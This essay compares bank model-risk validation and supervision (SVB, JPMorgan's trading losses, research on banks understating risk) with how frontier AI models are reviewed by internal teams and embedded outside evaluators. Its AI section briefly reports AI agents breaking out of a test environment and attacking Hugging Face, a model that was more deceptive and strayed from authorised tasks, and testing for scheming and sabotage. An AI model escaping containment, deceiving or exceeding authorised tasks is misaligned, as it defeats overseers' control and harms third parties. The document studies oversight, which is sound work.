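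The direction of the model changes was another sign. For every change, a bank can record how much it raises or lowers measured risk on the same positions. If both directions were equally likely, eight reductions in a row would happen by chance once in 256 times. SVB is known to have lowered its measured risk this way three times, once by changing its deposit assumptions and twice by changing its stress test. Three reductions in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. The timing is stronger evidence, because SVB made all three changes while its models showed a breach or a shortfall. By contrast, when SVB rebuilt its stress test after criticism from examiners, the new version revealed the shortfall.

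Comparing forecasts with results would also have helped. SVB's model predicted that rising rates would increase the bank's net interest income, the interest it earns minus the interest it pays. Net interest income fell instead. The bank did not back-test its interest-rate models, and examiners did not issue a finding that the models were unreliable until November 2022.

One sign was public. SVB had published EVE in its annual reports for a decade but dropped it without explanation from the report it filed on 24 February 2023, according to Bloomberg Law. Any reader who compared that report with the previous year's could have noticed, but by then it was too late to do much about it because the bank collapsed 14 days after the filing.

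### A worked findings log

Suppose a bank approves a boosted-tree model for small-business loans on 1 March, with five findings still open. The log might look like this:

| Finding | Severity | Owner | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can change live parameters without approval | Critical | Head of engineering | 15 March | The system removes their access |
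| A new source of income data is in use before validation | High | Head of data | 30 April | The model reverts to the version without it |
| Applicants have shifted since testing (PSI of 0.20) and nobody knows why | Medium | Head of monitoring | 31 May | The system caps new loans at $50 million a month |
| The model predicts 4% defaults among restaurants, but 6% defaulted | High | Head of small-business lending | 30 June | Staff assess every restaurant loan by hand |
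| The documents don't explain how the bank chooses reasons for refusals | Low | Lead developer | 30 September | The finding becomes medium and goes to the chief risk officer |

Validators set the severity of each finding, and only they can close it, after testing the repair. If the model's owners could do either, they might understate their own problems or declare them solved too early.

On 25 June the head of small-business lending asks for three more months to rebuild the part of the model that covers restaurants. The chief risk officer can grant one extension in writing, perhaps with an overlay. A second request would go to the board's risk committee. The log keeps the original deadline beside the new one, because otherwise a finding that the bank has postponed six times would look as if it had never been late.

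If nobody grants the extension, the software sends restaurant applications to staff from 1 July. Handling 40 applications a week at three hours each takes 120 hours, or about three full-time employees. The lending division pays for them, so its head has a reason to finish the repair.

An automatic consequence must do less harm than the flaw it responds to. Sending loan applications to staff is slow but tolerable, whereas switching off a fraud model at midnight could cost far more than leaving a moderate flaw in place for another month. Automatic consequences also give developers a reason to press validators for long deadlines and low ratings before findings enter the log. The bank can look for this pressure by comparing ratings across divisions and checking whether flaws that later caused losses were first rated "low".

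## How internal audit and supervisors check the reviewers

A bank can keep a tidy findings log and still validate its models poorly, because its validators may overlook flaws or give way when the business wants a model approved. Internal auditors and the supervisor's examiners are supposed to notice this. The auditors work for the bank but usually report to a committee of its board, so they depend less on the executives who want the model. The examiners can demand that the bank make changes.

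### Auditing a validation without repeating it

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve gives internal auditors the job of evaluating whether a bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective. It describes this role only for banks that include audit in those practices, so a bank could leave its auditors out without departing from the text.

Suppose auditors look at the validation of a mortgage model. In a report dated 3 June, the validator writes that the model performed well on 200,000 older loans. If the auditors find from access records that the validator first opened the loan files on 5 June, they know without using statistics that something is wrong with the report. They can also pick ten findings that validators closed in the past year and ask for evidence that each problem was fixed.

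Auditors find it harder to judge whether the validator asked the right questions. A validator might run every test in the bank's policy and never notice that the loans in the model's data all date from years of rising house prices. To catch that, the auditors would need to know nearly as much about mortgage models as the validator, and a bank that struggles to hire good validators will also have trouble finding auditors with those skills.

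JPMorgan's auditors reviewed the Chief Investment Office's credit trading in November 2007 and rated its controls satisfactory, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014). OCC examiners identified weaknesses in the audit of that office as early as 2010. Banks can also fail to act on sound audit findings, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

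### What examiners look at

The OCC's trading specialists usually complete four to six targeted examinations a year, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014). They follow trades through the bank's systems, test its data and valuations, and interview traders, risk managers and auditors. Between examinations, they read the bank's risk reports. The Federal Reserve keeps full-time examiners at the largest institutions.

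An examiner checking a bank's models would naturally start with the inventory. If a bank lists 1,000 models and 50 of them are in use without approval, an examiner who picks 40 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If only five models lack approval, the chance drops to 18%. Sorting the whole list by approval status is faster and, if the list is accurate, finds them all. The examiner can test the list's accuracy by tracing the figures in the bank's risk reports back to the models that supplied them. A comparison like this would have exposed the 40 disapproved VaR models that JPMorgan was still using.

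Validation reports show which tests the validators ran, and the findings log shows which fixes are late. Files on disputed approvals may be the most useful. If validators rejected a model on Monday and approved it on Thursday, the examiner can ask what changed. The developers may have fixed an error, or the trading desk may have exceeded its risk limit and needed a lower risk figure.

Examiners can also help the bank's own validators. The head of lending may ignore a validator's complaint about missing documents, but the same complaint is harder to ignore when it comes from an examiner.

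### What supervisors missed at JPMorgan

Two agencies were responsible for supervising the trades that cost JPMorgan $6.2 billion. The Federal Reserve supervised the holding company, mostly through the New York Fed. The OCC supervised the national bank, which first recorded the trades. At the end of each month the bank moved the positions to a subsidiary that the Federal Reserve regulated. OCC examiners told the Treasury Office of Inspector General that they did not know what the Federal Reserve required of such subsidiaries or whether it reviewed the transfers.

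The New York Fed had recognised the Chief Investment Office as a risk years earlier. In 2008 its staff planned a review of the office's trading for the bank's own profit. In August 2009 a Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination of the office, and in 2010 New York staff planned an examination of its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General found that the New York Fed carried out none of the three and did not discuss any of them with the OCC.

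Its staff had a lot to do after the financial crisis. JPMorgan also looked healthier than its rivals, so it was hard to argue for more examiners there. In the summer of 2011 a reorganisation replaced nearly the entire JPMorgan team. Only two people stayed, and neither had worked on the office's governance or market risk. The new team then spent much of its time on an industry-wide stress test.

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General also concluded that the New York Fed had relied too heavily on a review that JPMorgan's own auditors had finished in the first half of 2009. On 6 April 2012, two weeks after Ina Drew stopped the trading, Federal Reserve staff learned from press articles how significant the trades were.

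The missing examinations might not have prevented the loss. The inspector general declined to predict whether they would have found the specific weaknesses. All three would probably have preceded the new VaR model, and at the start of 2011 the portfolio was only $4 billion in notional value. But an examination of governance in 2010 might have shown that the office paid little attention to its limits.

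In July 2010 the OCC examined the office's investments and found that the office lacked risk management policies. The OCC issued a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank is expected to act on. The bank's response was unsatisfactory, but the OCC neither challenged it nor checked later whether the bank had complied. Examiners knew that the office's internal audit was weak and planned to look at it again in 2012. The Treasury Office of Inspector General believes that a stronger and earlier response from the OCC might have limited the losses.

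Examiners also had bank reports showing that the portfolio's risk was increasing, but they did not ask about its unusual results. In late 2011 the portfolio gained about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt. If the airline had failed three weeks later, the position would have expired and earned nothing. A profit like that is a warning, because a desk that can unexpectedly make $400 million can probably lose as much. In its internal review, the OCC advised examiners to investigate outsized gains and set target dates for closing findings. It also concluded that managers at the bank's investment office had not been forthcoming about their strategy.

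In January 2013, after the bank had lost the money and replaced the VaR model, the OCC ordered it, among other things, to submit a plan for proper board oversight of the trading. The OCC later fined the bank $300 million, about five days of its 2012 profit.

Outsiders can't fully judge how the supervisors performed, because US law exempts bank examination records from disclosure. The Treasury's auditors had to black out the details of the 2010 finding before publishing their work.

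### Evidence that banks shade their estimates

Researchers have also looked beyond JPMorgan to test whether banks in general understate risk when doing so lowers the capital they must hold. The most convincing evidence comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), which uses German data to compare different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower.

From 2007, German banks could calculate capital requirements for loans with either a standard method or their own models. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 chose their own models. They moved their loans to these models in stages, as supervisors approved the model for each group of loans. So for several years, a bank's estimate of a firm's probability of default determined how much capital the bank needed for some loans but not others.

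When these banks lent to the same firm, those that used their estimates of its default risk to calculate capital produced estimates 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. The estimates should have been similar, because both groups were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year. At the median estimate of 0.38%, the difference reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

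The estimates were also below the actual default rates. Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that using the actual rates would have raised the required capital on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks charged higher interest on the same loans, which suggests they recognised the risk when they set prices.

The estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the new method took over, so nobody seems to have simply lowered the old figures. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform. In 2010, estimates for loans from the first year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans from the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who hears that a customer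 has lost a big contract may be less inclined to record this if it makes the loan more expensive for the bank.

Banks had to validate these models every year, but a back-test at one bank would often miss a bias of this size. Suppose a bank has 2,000 borrowers whose true probability of default is 0.38%, but its model predicts 0.285%, a quarter less. The bank expects 5.7 defaults, while the true average is 7.6. Even if defaults are independent, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so one year's results would rarely reveal the difference. A supervisor that collects estimates from many banks can compare them for the same firm, as the researchers did, without waiting for anyone to default.

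Plosser and Santos (2014) made a similar comparison in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, using large loans that several banks had issued jointly. Their data cover 14,870 loans and 15 American and foreign banks from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they compared every bank's estimated probability of default with the median estimate among the banks that shared the loan.

Banks with less capital reported less risk. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio (its core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower on average. The median estimate was 0.70%. The link was stronger for private companies than for public ones, and banks have more room for judgement about private companies because less information is available.

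Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against actual defaults, so this comparison doesn't establish whose estimates were right. The banks with more capital might have been too cautious. But weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained less of the interest those banks charged, which is hard to attribute to optimism alone.

The bias may not be universal either. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large US banks and found that only a few set default probabilities systematically above or below the median bank's, though many differed systematically in how much they expected to lose on each default.

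### Exceptions after a bank loses capital

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) looked for the same behaviour in trading models, using 497 quarterly reports from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A correct 1% VaR should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter with 63 trading days, however much capital the bank has. The average was 0.54, but when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter.

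The result depends heavily on the 2007–2009 crisis, when the banks averaged 1.52 exceptions a quarter, compared with 0.09 before and 0.15 afterwards. A bank with a poor model could have lost money in the crisis and had many exceptions without anyone intending to understate risk.

Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the Basel Committee's green and amber zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring extra scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Once a bank has five, it has less to lose by keeping its VaR low. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A model's quality is unlikely to change that sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth, although a bank that has just had its fifth may also be in the middle of a bad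 run.

They also found that when banks had less capital, their reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility. This would happen if staff chose data from calmer periods or gave recent turbulence less weight. Either choice could look reasonable to a validator who saw it on its own.

The researchers who linked low estimates to banks' capital needs could not observe the validators. They measured the bias that remained after validation, so their results show that validation did not eliminate it, but not how large it would have been without validation. Some validators may have objected and been overruled, while others may have approved a series of defensible assumptions that all happened to lower the result. Researchers would need the rejected versions of the models and the correspondence about them to tell these cases apart, and banks rarely release either. The data also end in 2012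 or 2013, soon after SR 11-7 appeared, so they provide little evidence about whether that guidance helped.

### Whether SR 11-7 was a rule

SR 11-7 never had the force of law, but its legal status was disputed. In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under the Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and the Federal Reserve had not submitted SR 11-7.

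GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), a legal opinion of 22 October, concluded that the Federal Reserve's guidance letters were rules under the Congressional Review Act, because they set out expectations for banks' future conduct and could lead banks to change how they operated. The Federal Reserve replied that the letters were not binding, but GAO considered this irrelevant because the Act also covers guidance documents.

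GAO found SR 11-7 to be a rule only for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act. The opinion did not make the guidance binding or strike it down, but it did allow Congress to act. *Congressional Review Act* (Brannon and Carey, 2024) explains that when an agency has not submitted a rule to Congress, Congress has treated the publication of such an opinion in its official record as a substitute, which lets members vote to overturn the guidance. SR 11-7 nevertheless remained in place until the agencies replaced it. GAO's reasoning might well apply to SR 26-2, which also describes practices that could lead banks to change their operations.

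### Two changes in 2026

Non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism", so examiners can now act on poor model risk management only if they find a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets a higher threshold for formal findings.

Examiners can now issue a matter requiring attention in two situations, according to an OCC bulletin (2026). The first is an actual violation of a banking law or regulation. The second is a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. That practice must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be one that could reasonably be expected to harm them materially or to threaten the deposit insurance fund with a material loss.

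For lesser weaknesses, examiners can make a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on it or show it to the board. Examiners may not ask for a plan or track whether the bank responded. The OCC will generally give a bank the chance to correct a problem before taking enforcement action. It has also deleted an appendix on banks with persistent weaknesses from its enforcement manual.

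The agencies attribute SR 26-2 to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and say they want an approach that fits each bank's risks. Defenders of the change often argue that the old guidance had become a checklist, but that criticism does not appear in SR 26-2. The OCC is more direct about the August rule. It says it is critical that examiners put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. There is a good case for this because examiners have limited time. The New York Fed skipped examinations partly because it lacked staff, and an examiner who spends a week on missing signatures has less time to investigate how a portfolio made $400 million.

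The main objection to the new test is that processes often fail while financial harm is still hard to demonstrate. When the OCC criticised the Chief Investment Office's missing policies in July 2010, JPMorgan was shrinking the credit portfolio, which earned only $150 million that year. An examiner applying the test would have had to argue that weak policies there could materially harm one of the world's largest banks. If that argument failed, the examiner could have made an observation but would have been barred from tracking it. The Treasury Office of Inspector General criticised the OCC for failing to follow up.

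Even the eventual loss might not count as material harm. JPMorgan earned $21.3 billion in 2012, 12% more than the year before, and its Tier 1 capital grew from about $150 billion to $160 billion. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General noted that the losses had not threatened the bank's solvency. The OCC might still have acted, because it says it expects more of large and complex banks, but the bank's lawyers would have had a reasonable argument that the harm was not material.

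Opaque models make the new test harder to meet. An examiner may be able to show that a bank didn't validate a neural network properly, but not what the network will do in a recession. The bank would need thorough validation to find that out. In the bunq case, the Dutch central bank similarly could not prove that an unfamiliar method was inadequate. The changes also weaken validators inside American banks, who can no longer warn a reluctant executive that examiners will criticize the bank just for ignoring the guidance.

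Putting financial risk first is a sensible way to rank findings. The ban on tracking lesser findings is harder to defend, because an examiner can record whether a bank responded in very little time, and a weakness that several banks leave unfixed for years may deserve another look.

### A named manager and prior approval

UK supervisors can question the senior manager who is answerable for model risk under SS1/23, and they don't have to prove financial harm first. If 40 disapproved models are still running, that manager can't easily blame a committee. However, a manager who fears personal blame may demand more paperwork from validators without improving their tests.

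Euro-area supervisors have more direct control over the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. A large bank can't use its own model to lower its capital requirement until the European Central Bank approves the model. US supervisors also approve models for calculating capital, and SR 26-2 does not change that.

Approval is slow and covers only some of a bank's models. The change to the new method took years, partly because German supervisors lacked the staff to examine all the models at once. Models that detect fraud or set loan prices may never go through this process. Approval also didn't remove the incentive to understate risk. The estimates that were 22% to 29% lower came from models that German supervisors had approved.

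## Who reviews frontier AI models today

Large euro-area banks need a supervisor's approval for their capital models, but neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law on frontier AI requires similar approval before release. Companies decide for themselves whether to release a model, mostly on the advice of their own staff. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside reviewers work in their offices.

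Reviewers look for two kinds of danger. A model may be able to do something harmful, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. It may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or cheating on tests. In both cases, reviewers then judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

### Who tests and who decides

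OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. In biology, for example, a Tier 2 model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and a Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Staff decide in advance which test scores would indicate that a model may have reached a higher tier, then run the tests before a release. They also consider other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

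The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards. The group only makes recommendations. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company's leadership makes the final decision and the board can reverse it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, a power that OpenAI confirmed in an agreement with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework by August 2026, so these rules may change.

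It is less clear how OpenAI now organises its testing staff. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that, in both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. That could work well if Jain's office combines their findings. Otherwise, each team might accept a risk that would look worse alongside the others.

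OpenAI also uses outside testers before release. For GPT-5, it arranged independent assessments of deception, hacking ability and other risks. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, tested GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside help. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model.

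Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to share it, along with the feedback they had received, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The policy gave neither internal nor outside reviewers a veto.

Anthropic publishes some of the argument behind its decisions as well as test results. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Two other Anthropic employees and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report, and Anthropic released both reviews with it. Anthropic now issues risk reports regularly. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic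 Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

METR reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR (2026) published one review of the version it originally received and another that took account of the planned changes, and it recommended that readers use the first review. Banks rarely publish comparable reviews.

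Google DeepMind sets its own capability thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reached an early alert for one of these thresholds, the company would draw up a response plan for approval by internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework gave no outsider the power to overrule them. Google publishes model cards that summarise its test results.

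Google was also among the companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include non-public information only with the company's approval. METR examined companies rather than single releases and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly.

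### Reviewers with a desk in the building

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests can't catch some of the worst problems. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That danger arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually ran their tests. Apollo Research also notes that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

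In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators and urged other companies to do the same. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that METR's team had started. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. It can require narrow redactions but can't veto their conclusions, a point Boero also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture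 and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Like bank examiners, METR's reviewers work inside the company they review, but they lack the examiners' authority. JPMorgan could not have asked the OCC's examiners to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and some of METR's people have close social ties to AI companies' employees. METR disclosed those ties itself. They are a real problem, though the field is small and anyone with the necessary expertise is likely to know people at the companies. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because choosing a better evaluator would not solve the problem.

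METR's early work shows both what this kind of access can produce and how much the public may not see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is useful for a reviewer to contradict a company publicly about whether a warning threshold has been reached.

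The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looks at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since how a company speeds up its research is among the things a rival would most like to know. Still, readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, METR says, had several plausible interpretations. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

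### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations, each with an agreed scope. Several details below come from the assessors' announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length. The table includes METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Reviewer | What it examines | Access | Publication |
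| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Employee-like | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' controls | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; remarks by staff need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour during one very large training run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
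| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Enough to analyse the models' internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will check, among other things, whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' controls, and whether anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice an attempt. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

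The most unusual restriction is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also makes facts that exist only in people's memories the hardest to publish.

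Employees may also find it hard to approach the assessors. If someone who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

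Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks from early December, after OpenAI has approved each of them. They can read models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They can also ask for more access, and they will report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says their access is not comparable to an employee's.

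Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. If the tests worked well on four released models and badly on the internal one, the public report would cover only the four. The full findings would go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, but no outside reviewer at either company, including Transluce, can halt a release itself.

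Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's September promise, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, because Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to helping the developers than to reviewing them. METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected.

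### Who pays

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raises money from donors and reported in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and says pooled or government funding would be better.

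Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole would probably meet that standard, since even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, could come to depend on such a contract much more heavily. Accenture also helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models, so a harsh evaluation could hurt that business. Banks have a similar problem when they pay consultants to validate their models, but an examiner can later inspect the consultants' work.

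### A shelved model and a dropped promise

The clearest public case of a review changing a decision was a company's internal review. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Jain said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

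On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases.

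OpenAI gave up a planned product in a very competitive market because of what its tests showed, and JPMorgan never did anything like that with the VaR model in 2012. The embedded assessors can't take credit in that role, because OpenAI announced them seven weeks later. OpenAI may also have lost little, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. As far as outsiders can tell, the executives accepted the result, so the case doesn't show what happens in the harder situation where executives want to sell a model that safety staff want to stop.

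Anthropic once tried to settle that kind of conflict in advance by promising, in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause developing more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped these unilateral commitments. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

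On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

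Anthropic's argument about competition has some force. A bank that stops using a bad model doesn't usually worry that a rival will use a worse one and endanger everybody. But the change weakens the position of reviewers, who could once point to a public promise to stop if they found a required safeguard missing, and now have to persuade executives that stopping is worthwhile. Amodei's September proposal partly addresses this by treating embedded evaluators as the way to verify any commitments companies make together about the pace of development. If several companies agreed to slow down, each would want reliable evidence that the others were doing so.

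### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can follow the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

The code requires more internal review than any of the companies' own promises do. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, and supporting and monitoring the people who manage them. They must also assign someone, and the code suggests a head of internal audit, to give the board or another suitable independent body assurance that the whole process works. Signatories must generally have independent outside evaluators test their models too, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Signatories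 send their reports on each model to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model, how they use third parties to assess those risks, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. They must also report whether outside evaluators took part in assessing each new frontier model. Employees who work on risk get protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to tell the company about dangers.

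SB 53 doesn't say how independent the reviewers must be. A developer could publish a framework under which the safety team reports to the head of product, and comply with the law by following it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, so the law works best on developers that have already promised a good review.

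OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address both sets of rules. It promises to reassess the framework every 12 months and to publish any material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. Legal and compliance staff review whether the people managing risk follow the framework, but the document doesn't name anyone whose job is to give the board independent assurance. Someone may still have that job, since the document is only a public summary of what OpenAI has prepared for the EU.

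### The missing auditors

Three years earlier, Schuett (2023) had argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the leading developers should create this role, with auditors who report directly to the board. Schuett observed that the developers did not seem to follow best practices in risk governance. Auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also warned that auditors would slow the company down, that senior managers might capture them, and that their value would depend on their ability to recognise bad practices.

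The rules have since moved closer to Schuett's position, but it is hard to tell how far the companies have. Anthropic is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that requires regular internal audits of the management system. However, the auditors need only report to the relevant managers, not to the board. They might confirm that a risk assessment took place and that the right people signed it without checking whether its conclusion was sound.

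Alphabet, Google DeepMind's listed parent company, has an internal audit function and already had one when Schuett wrote. OpenAI may have to create one if it goes public, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, though Nasdaq does not. Auditors hired to meet that requirement usually start with the accounts, and would examine the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra only if the board asked.

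## Which bank practices would work for frontier AI

Besides internal audit, frontier AI companies could copy some bank practices with little change. The rest depend on things AI companies lack, such as a record of past losses, capital to absorb errors, and examiners with legal powers.

### An inventory of uses

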